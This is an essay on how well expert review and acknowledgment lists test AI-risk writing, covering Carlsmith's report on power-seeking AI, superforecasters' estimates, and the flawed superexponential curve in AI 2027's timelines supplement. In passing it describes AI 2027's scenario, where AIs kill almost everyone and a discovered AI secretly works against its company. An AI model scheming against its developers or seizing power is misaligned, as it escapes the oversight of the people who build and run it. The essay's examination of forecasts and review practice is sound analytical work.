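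The bias Soares described can't have produced Thorstad's estimate, because someone who was merely cautious at every step would have ended up near 1.6%, tens of thousands of times higher. But an estimate as low as Thorstad's requires great confidence, and Carlsmith could fairly ask whether anyone should be 99.9% sure that a technology nobody has built will be about as easy to align as to misalign.

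### Twenty-one superforecasters

The second group to review the report was 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, from the company Good Judgment. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over under a $231,000 contract after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023.

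Carlsmith compared their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table adds the median answers of Open Philanthropy's earlier reviewers. It leaves out Soares, who merged several premises, and any premise a reviewer left blank.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Open Philanthropy's reviewers, median | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
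|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced systems are possible | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |

The superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. The 1% is their aggregate answer for the whole argument. Multiplying the medians in the last column would not reproduce it, because the median forecaster differs from premise to premise.

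The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. They thought advanced systems were more likely to arrive and alignment was more likely to be hard, and their estimate on alignment matched the median of Open Philanthropy's reviewers. The large differences were on the later premises, where the superforecasters thought it much less likely that badly aligned systems would do enormous damage, and even less likely that humanity would then fail to regain control. Those questions depend on governments, companies and armies as well as on AI, and alignment researchers have no obvious advantage in answering them.

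The superforecasters did see some risk. When asked separately about AGI, they gave a 40% chance that it would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith noted that this 40% could be consistent with their 80% for his first premise, because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure they differed enough to explain so large a gap. Some of the superforecasters may have understood his premises differently than he did.

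### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate from 5% to over 10%, moving further from the median of 2% in the ten invited reviews that were public by then. He gave no reason in the notes he added to the report, but he had told Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. The more pessimistic reviewers may therefore have influenced him more than the others did.

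The gap between his estimate and the superforecasters' was wider than the comparison of 5% with 1% suggests, since his latest published estimate was over 10%. After they replied, he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards theirs. He gave three main reasons for not moving further.

Carlsmith had read the superforecasters' written arguments, and few had changed his mind. That is a good reason if their case rests on those arguments. But he himself thought that much of a forecaster's skill might lie in weighing considerations, which is hard to put into a review, so a forecaster can be good at it without being able to persuade an author. An author who shares an assumption with his colleagues is also likely to find arguments against it weak.

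Carlsmith reasonably doubted how far to trust superforecasters on events decades away, where their record is less proven. He added that the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record means little. But he and his earlier reviewers don't have a proven record on such questions either. The forecasters' doubts about the fourth and fifth premises were empirical, and a good record on shorter-term questions should count for something there.

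Finally, Carlsmith had already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk is lower than he does. Probability theory supports a small change if he really expected the result. Suppose his estimate was 10%, he thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would give a lower figure than his, and any other result would have raised his estimate to 14%. A lower figure should then have reduced it to 9%, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%. Carlsmith accepted this reasoning and believed he would have predicted a lower figure. But he hadn't made a forecast beforehand, so nobody can check how much he had allowed for.

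In 2021 Joe Carlsmith warned that his circle was selected for concern about AI. Reviews from superforecasters later gave him a way to correct for that, but he made little use of it. That doesn't make him wrong, since superforecasters may share a bias too. They made up nine of the eleven sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

### How different were the two groups?

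The groups differed in too many ways to attribute the lower figure to being outside the funder's network. Most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had worked on AI or philosophy, while Good Judgment's superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts and only some counted as AI experts. Most of the earlier reviewers wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, whereas the superforecasters finished in 2023. The superforecasters could also discuss their answers with one another before settling on them. To isolate the network's effect, someone would have to ask AI specialists inside and outside it the same questions at the same time.

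The two groups' medians, 2.75% and 1%, were also fairly close. The gap between them is much smaller than the gap between Soares's and Garfinkel's estimates, or between either of those and Thorstad's. An author who wanted to know whether other people found the risk lower could have learned that from the funder's own reviewers. The superforecasters made it clearer where the disagreement lay.

In a later essay, Carlsmith accepted a framing objection that doesn't appear in his short summaries of the twelve reviews. He wrote that arguments for AI risk rarely look closely at what motivates an AI, or at the trade-offs it would face in deciding whether to seek power when it might fail, and he called his own 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this. A critic replied that people had been pointing out the problem for a long time. One of the twelve reviewers may have raised it in a full review, but if so,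 Carlsmith did not count it among that reviewer's main objections.

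## What did the early readers of AI 2027 catch, and what did they miss?

AI 2027 had many more early readers than Carlsmith's report, but they still missed a basic flaw in one of its appendices.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was the first major release from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI. It tells the story of a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until, during 2027, they surpass humans at every task. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging.

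The flaw was in one of the story's five research supplements, the timelines forecast that Lifland wrote with Nikola Jurkovic. It estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

### How many people read the drafts?

The team has given different totals for the scenario's early readers. On the scenario's front page, it mentions feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, it says "hundreds of people" reviewed the text. Kokotajlo wrote in a forum comment that the number was about a hundred. These figures may all be honest, since some people who looked at a draft probably sent no comments.

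The acknowledgments name 79 readers who agreed to be thanked publicly. They include Carlsmith and Neel Nanda, who belong to the same small circle as in the last case, where Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nanda had all reviewed Carlsmith's report. A few of the 79 were also contributors, including Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast, and Tolga Bilge, who supplied estimates for it.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure built the website, said AI 2027 had "the single most intense set of review and feedback requests" he had seen for a big writing project. He said he had seen comments from many dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, over many dozens of revisions, with a lot of attention to technical disagreements. He admitted he was biased because he had helped make many of the choices. Another participant suspected that bio anchors, an earlier forecast of AI timelines, had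 received better reviews.

### The sceptics Kokotajlo named

After publication, a climate researcher suggested that scenarios aimed at a wide audience should go through a stricter process, partly because frightening forecasts can harm people's mental health. Before release, a sample of experts, including critics of short timelines, would have to vouch for the work's rigour. Alternatively, experts could publish commentaries alongside the report so less informed readers could see the main disagreements.

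Kokotajlo replied that about a hundred people from companies, non-profits, academia and government had given feedback. He named two who did not share his views but had read a draft and liked it. One was Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of short timelines. The other was Dean Ball, whom Kokotajlo placed closer to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go faster.

Marcus writes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that he read "a little piece of it in draft". When titotal, the scenario's best-known critic, wrote that some reviewers had seen only bits of the text, someone objected that Marcus had received the full draft and all the supplements, so it would be more accurate to say that he had *read* only bits. If so, the team gave a prominent sceptic the chance to find the flaw, but he didn't take it.

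He mostly approved of the project's attempt to alarm people into preparing for AI, and said that at first he liked it for that reason. But he called it a work of fiction, not science. He complained that the authors never explain how each AI in the story gives rise to the next, never estimate how likely other scenarios are, and ignore the field's long history of missed deadlines. To illustrate how unlikely he thought the darker ending was, he supposed that it needed eight independent developments with a 5% chance each, which gives odds of about 1 in 26 billion. Soares had objected to the same kind of multiplication in Carlsmith's report.

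The climate researcher had asked for sceptics who would vouch for the work's rigour, and Kokotajlo had cited a sceptic who liked it. Marcus's article shows how different liking the work can be from vouching for its rigour. Ball's absence from the list of 79 people doesn't cast doubt on Kokotajlo's account, since the list includes only people who agreed to be named.

### What the early readers contributed

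The team didn't publish the comments, so much of what the readers caught isn't publicly known. When someone asked Habryka, an insider with access to the documents, whether any reviewer had raised titotal's main criticisms, he said he didn't know and would have to search the comments on about ten versions.

A few contributions are public. David Abecassis, who gave early ideas and feedback, wrote an alternative branch of the story, which the team links to in the acknowledgments. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own estimates for the timelines supplement. Using the team's model, they got a median date of 2032 for a superhuman coder, while the main authors got 2027 or 2028. The team graphed all three forecasts at the top of the supplement.

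The readers disagreed about more than dates. Steve Newman, one of the 79, later published an essay arguing that AI 2027 was a bet against Amdahl's law, according to AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Amdahl's law says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. The takeoff supplement, which covers how quickly AI improves once it automates research, implied a speed-up of about 250 times. If 1% of the work had to continue at its old pace, the speed-up could not exceed 100 times. Newman thought there would be at least one such bottleneck.

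The team answered Newman by endorsing a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who was also among the 79 people it thanked. Greenblatt argued that once AIs are better than the best human researchers, no task is left that only humans can do, so a critic would have to show that computing power for experiments is the bottleneck. Newman had objected to the framing, because he doubted that AI research is the kind of work that can accelerate so much. If he raised this objection privately before publication, there is no sign of it in the finished scenario.

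Kokotajlo had considered at least one objection that AI 2027 doesn't address, and readers saw his answer only after Wei Dai raised it. In the slowdown ending, the company discovers that one of its AIs is working against it, and Dai asked why such a capable AI would not notice it had been discovered and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had thought about before. He had left the story unchanged because it could make sense in several ways, for example if the AI was brilliant at research but poor at office politics.

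### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The timelines supplement starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR expresses an AI's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. The supplement uses an 80% success rate and a starting horizon of 15 minutes. One of its two methods estimates how many times the horizon must double before an AI counts as a superhuman coder, and how long those doublings will take.

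Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and about as much to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The total time for all the doublings that will ever happen is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

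| Doublings completed | Months at a constant 4.5 each | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 90 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 225 | 44.8 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 45 |

On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. An AI that starts at 15 minutes gets there in about 37 months. One that starts at 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, gets there in just under 45 months, about eight months later. If every doubling took the same time, the shorter starting horizon would delay it by more than 13 years. These figures leave out the model's other adjustments, including a further speed-up from AI helping with AI research.

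Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published this criticism in June 2025 in a long analysis of the timelines model. He credited an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, with prompting him to look more closely. Johnson, posting on Reddit as Mambo-12345, had changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median did move, to 2035, because the full model also included exponential growth.

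The team answered Johnson within weeks of the launch. It admitted that its implementation of the curve was quick and dirty, but said nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because the reasons for expecting superexponential growth hold only for AIs that can already do fairly long tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, another of the 79 early readers, argued similarly in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Mowshowitz agreed that the experiment showed something was wrong, but thought it was acceptable for a model of runaway progress to produce nonsense once progress had run away.

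That is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but the 45-month limit also affects realistic cases. If the true horizon in early 2025 was 5 minutes instead of 15, a superhuman coder would arrive little more than a month later on the superexponential curve, compared with about seven months later if doublings take constant time. The date instead depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months, and at 20%, it would be 22.5 months. Titotal pointed out that the team had fixed the figure at 10% without explaining why or allowing for uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed that the model should have allowed for more uncertainty.

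The team had argued that growth looked even more superexponential given that companies now released models sooner after training them. Titotal also showed that this weakened the case for superexponential growth, because earlier releases would account for some of the apparent acceleration. And he noticed that a graph the team had shared publicly did not match its model's typical output.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted both points, removed the argument about release dates and apologised for the graph. The team had promised $100 to anyone who found an error and paid titotal $500. Lifland still thought superexponential growth plausible, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed much easier to him than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He first wrote that the critique would not move the team's median much, but later edited the reply to say it plausibly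 would.

None of this shows that the forecast date was wrong. A poor model can produce a good date by luck, or because its authors adjusted it to fit sound intuitions. But a reader who took the curve as independent support for 2027 was relying on weak evidence.

### Did the early readers share the assumption or skip the appendix?

One of the AI 2027 authors, almost certainly Lifland, explained publicly how early readers missed the flaw. The team had sent the timelines supplement to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. The team also asked a few people to review the forecast specifically, most notably the FutureSearch forecasters, who then became co-authors. The team mainly wanted them to estimate the model's parameters and did not specifically ask about the choices behind the model. They formed some opinions about those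 choices anyway and preferred the supplement's other method, but nobody raised titotal's criticisms.

A hundred or more people read the story, but only a handful read the timelines model. As the earlier calculation showed, a long list of readers does little to catch flaws in a part of the document that few of them read.

The few specialist reviewers had an assignment that invited corrections. A forecaster asked how long the first doubling takes can answer "four months" or "seven months" without considering whether each later doubling should take a constant percentage less time. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had asked Carlsmith's reviewers directly whether his framing made sense to them. FutureSearch's later median shows that its forecasters were willing to disagree with the authors about the numbers. The team described the forecasters' work as independent, and the estimates may well have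 been, but they were used in a model the team had designed.

Inattention seems to me the better explanation of why nobody caught the 45-month limit. Many of the named readers could have found it, either by doing a sum that many students learn at school or by changing the model's starting value once. Expecting AGI soon would not have made the mathematics harder for them.

Scepticism wasn't enough to reveal the problem either. Marcus doubted the conclusion and had the supplement, but by his own account read little of the draft. In his later article, he called the supplement thoughtful and interesting. He objected that it relied on a flawed METR graph and that its own forecasters allowed for much later dates, but he didn't object that the curve reaches infinity at a set date. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, also admits that its author missed the full extent of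 the model's weirdness. Johnson and titotal found the problem by working with the model rather than just reading about it.

Shared beliefs may still explain some of the inattention. Someone who already thinks 2027 is plausible has little reason to check a calculation that reaches the same conclusion. Titotal had a reason, since much of his blog debunks predictions of this kind, but even he intended to ignore AI 2027 until it kept spreading. The published evidence doesn't show whether readers who skipped the supplement did so for lack of time or because the answer looked right.

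After June, the authors and Mowshowitz conceded particular mistakes but still shared the assumption that longer tasks become progressively easier for an AI to master. They may be right, but Titotal doubted this for humans and even more for language models, which have many more examples of short tasks than of long ones to learn from. This disagreement was about the model's starting assumption, and the same people would probably not have raised it by reading more closely.

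### The 5% defence

The same author said the team had put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario, which they considered much more valuable. He was surprised that so much of the best criticism concerned timelines, and wished more of it had addressed the scenario or the takeoff forecast. He and Kokotajlo were also less attached to the curve than its critics assumed. They had added the time-horizon method late, as a simpler alternative to the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which they preferred.

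That method first estimates when AI will reach the top score on a test of research engineering, then adds time for the differences between test tasks and real work. It depends much less on the superexponential assumption. But titotal criticised this method too, partly because the authors had fitted a curve to the data and then adjusted the date for the top score by judgement. Lifland defended such adjustments but agreed that the write-up should have made them clear and that the test might not belong in the model at all. Preferring this method therefore makes the 45-month limit less important but doesn't answer other parts of the critique.

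Whether 5% was too little depends on what the supplement was for, and people close to the project described its purpose differently. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, wrote that the supplements turned a cool story into a "research-backed debate contribution". Habryka thought of the timelines model as a rough sanity check, like a quick estimate in the middle of a blog post, and wondered whether the project would have been better without the supplements. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the timelines and takeoff forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

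Kokotajlo's account falls somewhere between these. He had picked 2027 as his median when the project began, using general arguments and a crude version of what became the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication. The team considered shifting the whole story by a year but decided this would take a lot of work and change none of the implications. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

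Lifland also told AXRP that by the time the supplement existed in full, moving the story's dates would have taken a lot of work. A reader who found the flaw in the final weeks would probably have got the supplement corrected, but would have had to make 2027 look implausible to get the story changed.

Many readers assumed the model and the story were more closely connected than they were. One commenter had found that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the supplements had not generated the story. Another answered the 5% defence by pointing out that the early date was the most novel part of AI 2027 and the main reason for its impact, and that a model made with less effort is likely to contain more mistakes. I find that persuasive. The small share of effort explains how the flaw survived, but it was also a reason to trust the supplement less, and readers couldn't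 have known about it in April. Lifland said he might add a disclaimer that many of the parameters were intuitive guesses, but worried that people would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

### Is public criticism a form of peer review?

The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode proved his long-standing point that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Mowshowitz, who quotes him, called this absurd and wrote, "This is the peer! This is the review!" The team had published its reasoning and code, a capable stranger had criticised them in detail, the team had responded, and the model was improving as a result.

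The timing supports Mowshowitz's view. Strangers found the problem with the starting value within weeks of publication, after many months of private review had not revealed it. Lifland posted a revised model by 8 June, before titotal's critique appeared. Its median dates for superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, though it still gave a 25–40% chance of them by the end of 2027. Few journals could have sent the supplement out for review that quickly, and referees would rarely spend their spare time writing a report almost as long as the work under review.

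But one reader replied to Mowshowitz that Cowen's point was about getting careful criticism *before* publication. Almost a million people had visited the site within a few weeks, and many of them will never hear of titotal. An assigned referee would also have had to read the supplement, which almost none of the invited readers did.

dynomight (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, doubts that journals would have done better. Reviewers for journals come from the same community as the authors and tend to think in similar ways, so a whole discipline can accept a method that outsiders find absurd. Authors hide weaknesses to get papers accepted, and when somebody finds an error later, little usually happens. In dynomight's view, the exchange between titotal and the team was close to an ideal: one side published quickly, the other criticised bluntly but without accusing anyone of bad faith,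 and the authors accepted some points and explained why they rejected the rest.

A commenter replied that machine-learning research already has similar norms, and that detailed public critiques go almost entirely to famous work. Formal review at least makes an expert read little-known papers. Mowshowitz cheerfully accepts that critiques go to famous work, and tells authors who want peer review to earn it with views. The same flaw in an obscure alignment post would probably have gone uncorrected.

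Some of the exchange was private. Titotal corresponded with the authors before publishing his critique and had Lifland check it for factual errors, although Lifland disagreed with much of it. He chose the reader who knew the model best and had the most reason to object. Nanda, an early reader of AI 2027, defended titotal's decision to call the timeline model "bad" in his title, while Mowshowitz, who is on the same acknowledgment list, complained about it. Being on that list therefore did not predict which side they would take.

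### The later forecasts

Kokotajlo told the climate researcher that publishing sceptics' critiques alongside the work was a good idea, and that the team might do some version of it in future. The team has since released a new forecasting model, in December 2025, and AI 2040, its newest project as of the AXRP interview. Readers can check whether the team tried the idea in either release by looking for named sceptics' objections next to the forecasts.

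The December model still depends heavily on the assumption titotal questioned, that each doubling is easier than the last. When one reader set every doubling to be equally hard, the date for an automated coder moved to 2042. The reader told titotal that many people would like to read titotal's thoughts on the new version. Titotal replied that he wasn't very excited about revisiting the model but would probably look at it at some point, and that he wanted to see the team test it against real data.

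## Does a long acknowledgment list make a draft more convincing than it should be?

The AI 2027 team thanked 79 early readers by name, which would be a very long list in most fields. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Acknowledgement Texts in Web of Science* (2022) reports that authors thank an average of 3.4 people per paper in computer science, 9.0 in economics and 9.6 in oceanography. The 19 names in Hubinger's essay are more than five times the computer science average but only about twice the economics average, so the list might impress an AI researcher more than an economist.

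A long acknowledgment list may mostly reflect how many people the author knows. It would be a good reason to trust a draft if sound drafts attracted many more readers than unsound ones. The evidence on this from alignment research is almost all anecdotal, so the measurements below come from finance journals and from experiments on peer review.

### Credit, connections and approval

Díaz-Faes and Bordons (2017), in *Making visible the invisible through the analysis of acknowledgements in the humanities*, describe acknowledgments as voluntary recognition of people whose help deserves a mention but doesn't amount to authorship. An author who names commenters also shows who may have influenced the text and which people the author knows well enough to ask. Readers may also assume that the people named approve of the result.

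In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals to require written permission from everyone an author thanks, because acknowledgment "may imply endorsement" of a study's data and conclusions. The committee reserves authorship for people who, among other things, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. Someone who only commented doesn't have to do either, and may never have seen the published version.

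Alignment posts have no editor to make writers get readers' permission before naming them, though the AI 2027 team named only readers who had agreed to it. Asking permission protects people from seeming to endorse a draft against their will. It can also make the list more misleading, because readers who refuse to be named are probably more critical than average.

Wei Dai once guessed from the acknowledgments of a public post on AI strategy research that its three authors, like him, were not very "plugged in" to insider discussions of the subject. He had heard that people at places like OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were having these discussions in private documents. One of the three said the guess was right about themselves, but that the other two were better connected.

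Dai used the list to see who the authors' contacts were, and it worked well for that. He didn't conclude that the post was weak. He thought that, if money and dangerous information were not obstacles, it would probably be best for outsiders to start a parallel public discussion, because groups that work in different ways have different biases and blind spots. On that view, a list without well-known insiders might even count slightly in a draft's favour.

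### Thanked commenters and later citations

The best data on whether papers with more commenters turn out better come from finance. Rose and Georg (2021), in *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, collected 5,784 acknowledgment sections from papers published in six journals between 1997 and 2011. The median paper listed seven commenters and the longest list had 58, fewer than the 79 in AI 2027. Authors in the three top journals thanked an average of 10.7 commenters, compared with 6.2 in the other three.

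Rose and Georg then estimated how citations varied with the number of commenters, controlling for a paper's length, journal, year and number of authors, how often the authors had presented it, and the citation records of authors and commenters. Each additional commenter was associated with about 1.3% more citations, so ten more would be associated with about 14% more. They don't claim that the comments caused the extra citations.

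The link has several other possible explanations. A paper that already looks important attracts more and better commenters, so its citations may reflect how good it was before anyone commented. Commenters also hear about the paper early and may cite or recommend it, even if their comments changed nothing. Authors with many contacts have more people to ask for comments, and more people likely to read the published version. The figures fit this last explanation fairly well. The number of commenters had almost no correlation with the authors' own citation records (0.01), but a modest one (0.24) with how well connected the authors were in the network of who thanks whom.

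Part of the link probably comes from real help. Rose and Georg cite Alex Oettl's study, which used acknowledgments to identify especially helpful immunologists and found that the quality of researchers' work fell by 14% when they lost a helpful co-author. They also discuss Laband and Tollison's older study of 251 economics articles, in which the number of commenters stopped mattering once the analysis included how often others cited them. In Rose and Georg's much larger sample, the number still mattered.

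Citations can't show whether a paper's framing was right, a limit that also applies to Li's study of grant panels. The names on these lists also come largely from the authors' own circles. In 62% of the 5,147 papers Rose and Georg could check, at least one commenter thanked one of the authors in the commenter's own paper. Authors thanked a colleague from their own institution in 61% of the papers with usable data. The true shares are probably higher, because the dataset covers only six journals.

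Commenters' positions in the research network also matter. Papers whose commenters were close to other well-connected people were more likely to appear in a top journal. Those whose commenters linked otherwise separate groups of researchers were less likely to do so, but collected more citations in the long run. A reader who looks only for famous insiders on a list may therefore undervalue the less central names.

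### Do authors choose names to impress?

Economists have long suspected some authors of thanking people for tactical reasons. One of them, Daniel Hamermesh, described authors thanking someone who has never seen the paper, hoping the editor will then not choose that person as a referee. An author might also name eminent people to make a paper look better.

Rose and Georg think authors rarely invent comments or thank famous people just to impress readers. An author who thanks someone for a comment they never made risks their reputation if that person finds out. The vast majority of lists are alphabetical, whereas an author trying to impress would put the famous names first. In half of the papers, authors thanked people whom no other paper in the dataset mentions. The researchers thanked most often are also not reliably the most cited, since the correlation between the two never exceeds 0.4.

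This is decent evidence that authors don't compile lists mainly for effect. But famous names may still influence readers, who can easily spot one in an alphabetical list, even beside a few obscure names. Alignment authors who publish on forums still need to persuade readers, even though they have no referee to avoid.

Some scholars expect readers to judge papers by their acknowledgments. Räsänen and Louhiala (2021), in *Should Acknowledgments in Published Academic Articles Include Gratitude for Reviewers Who Reviewed*, asked editors and board members of bioethics journals whether authors should thank reviewers from journals that had rejected the paper. Of the 107 who replied, 71% agreed at least partly that they should if the reviewers' comments had improved it. But one of the most common worries was that revealing the rejections would make the author look bad. One respondent feared that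 it would "alter the perceptions of readers of the quality of the piece".

By custom, authors almost never thank reviewers from journals that rejected their paper. Räsänen and Louhiala point out that if many authors in a field started thanking them, readers might wrongly conclude that those who didn't had never had a paper rejected. An alignment author who names critics faces a similar disadvantage compared with one who names only friends. Courtesy also makes lists longer. One respondent said they took offence when an author used their comments without thanking them.

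### A Nobel laureate's name

Experiments on prestige give some indirect evidence of how readers respond to names. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review an economics manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw neither name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

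Smith's name also attracted reviewers. According to *Pandora's Box*, the researchers invited 3,300 people, and 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. People who accept because of a famous name may already admire the author and so review more kindly. To avoid this bias, the researchers randomly assigned one of the three versions to people who had accepted without seeing a name.

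A prominent name in the acknowledgments should have less effect than a prominent author's name, because a commenter hasn't taken responsibility for the text. The experiment also used a single manuscript and an extreme contrast, between an economist with 54,000 citations and one with 42.

Less dramatic signals of status may hardly matter. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that varied in the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. Perhaps a famous person sways reviewers more than a famous institution does. If so, a few well-known names on an alignment draft's acknowledgment list would impress readers more than a long row of people from a well-known company. But the two experiments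 differed in too many ways to be sure. For example, participants reviewed a full manuscript in one and rated abstracts in the other.

None of these studies varied the acknowledgment list. Researchers could test its effect directly and fairly cheaply by showing people the same alignment post with a long list, a short list or no list, then asking how far they trust its argument and whether they think the people named agree with it. Without such a test, the worry that long lists make alignment drafts too convincing depends on analogy and on how authors behave. For example, Kokotajlo answered a call for stricter review by citing about a hundred readers.

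### The climate experts in *What We Owe the Future*

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a popular book about longtermism, has a section on climate change. According to *a letter to the bulletin of atomic scientists*, Émile Torres claimed in that magazine that MacAskill's team had not consulted five of the climate experts thanked in the acknowledgments. The letter's author, who had helped with the book, called this an accusation of research misconduct and the most important of many things wrong with Torres's article.

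A climate expert who had reviewed part of *What We Owe the Future* also replied in public. The expert had not answered Torres's request for comment because it concerned one quotation instead of the whole book and seemed to them like a "gotcha". The expert said it had been very clear that the task was to review a chapter, and thought MacAskill had represented research on future emissions well.

This is good evidence against the consultation being a sham, but it comes from one person. The expert suspected that colleagues had been treated the same way but could not speak for them, so the reply doesn't establish what happened with each of the five. This expert broadly agreed with what MacAskill wrote about climate change, but the reply doesn't show whether other thanked experts disagreed.

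The expert thought a reviewer's job was to judge the science within their own field, not to challenge the author's ethical conclusions. MacAskill's team had asked specifically about emissions scenarios, but Torres's quotation was about whether farmers could still grow crops after the most extreme warming. The expert said that MacAskill's use of the agronomy research was beyond their expertise.

A reader who finds a climate scientist in a book's acknowledgments could easily assume that the scientist stands behind everything the book says about climate, even though someone else may have checked some of those passages. An expert who sees the job as answering a narrow question is also unlikely to object to the framing, however willing the author is to hear it. Alignment authors who send a specialist a chapter with a narrow question should expect a narrow answer, and the specialist's name will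 look the same in the list as that of someone who questioned the whole project.

### How much should a list change a reader's mind?

Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the strength of a long acknowledgment list as evidence depends on how often sound drafts carry one compared with unsound drafts. If both carry one equally often, the list is no evidence that a draft is sound, however many names it has.

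In an invented example, well-connected authors write 100 sound drafts and 100 unsound ones, so a reader who knows nothing else should be 50% confident that any one of them is sound. Long lists appear on 90% of the sound drafts and 80% of the unsound ones. Of the 170 drafts with long lists, 90 are sound, so the reader's confidence should rise only slightly:

90 / (90 + 80) = 53%.

Now suppose a known critic of the author's approach says publicly that the draft's main argument is right. If the critic would say this about 50% of sound drafts and 10% of unsound ones, the reader's confidence should rise much further:

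50 / (50 + 10) = 83%.

The table adds three other cases. All the shares are illustrative, and the reader starts at 50% each time.

| What the reader learns | Share of sound drafts | Share of unsound drafts | Reader's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-connected author has a long list | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A well-connected author has no long list | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| A newcomer has a long list | 40% | 20% | 67% |
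| A particular critic agrees | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| At least one of ten critics agrees | 99.9% | 65% | 61% |

A list becomes too convincing when readers underestimate how easily a well-connected author can collect names for a weak draft. A reader who thinks that only 30% of unsound drafts carry a long list, when the true share is 80%, will be 75% confident that a draft with a long list is sound, instead of 53%. People who circulate drafts themselves probably have a reasonable idea of the true share. Journalists, officials and newcomers have less evidence about it and are less able to check the argument themselves.

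An acknowledgment list of a given length can be stronger evidence of a draft's quality when the author is a newcomer. Someone without contacts has to persuade busy strangers to read a draft, and strangers are more likely to finish a good one. If so, long lists are most informative for newcomers, who are also the least likely to have them. It would be more surprising for a well-connected author to have no list than to have one, though there are innocent reasons for leaving it out, such as a deadline or a secret subject.

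Readers need to know how many critics an author asked, as the last row of the table shows. If ten critics judge an unsound draft independently, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing with it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If the author then reports only agreement, readers will probably think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

The 83% in the example also depends on the critic agreeing with the draft's argument. Praise for a document's purpose, like Marcus's for AI 2027, should leave a reader well below that figure, because a critic may praise the purpose even if the reasoning is unsound.

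### Courtesy, disclaimers and conflicts of interest

Defenders of long lists can reply that authors write them as a courtesy, not as evidence. Räsänen and Louhiala argue that everyone whose comments improved a paper deserves thanks, and many of these people get no other public credit. In the finance data, 56% of all researchers appear only as commenters. Dai noticed that some people who comment on alignment drafts rarely write in public, so an acknowledgment may be the only visible trace of their work.

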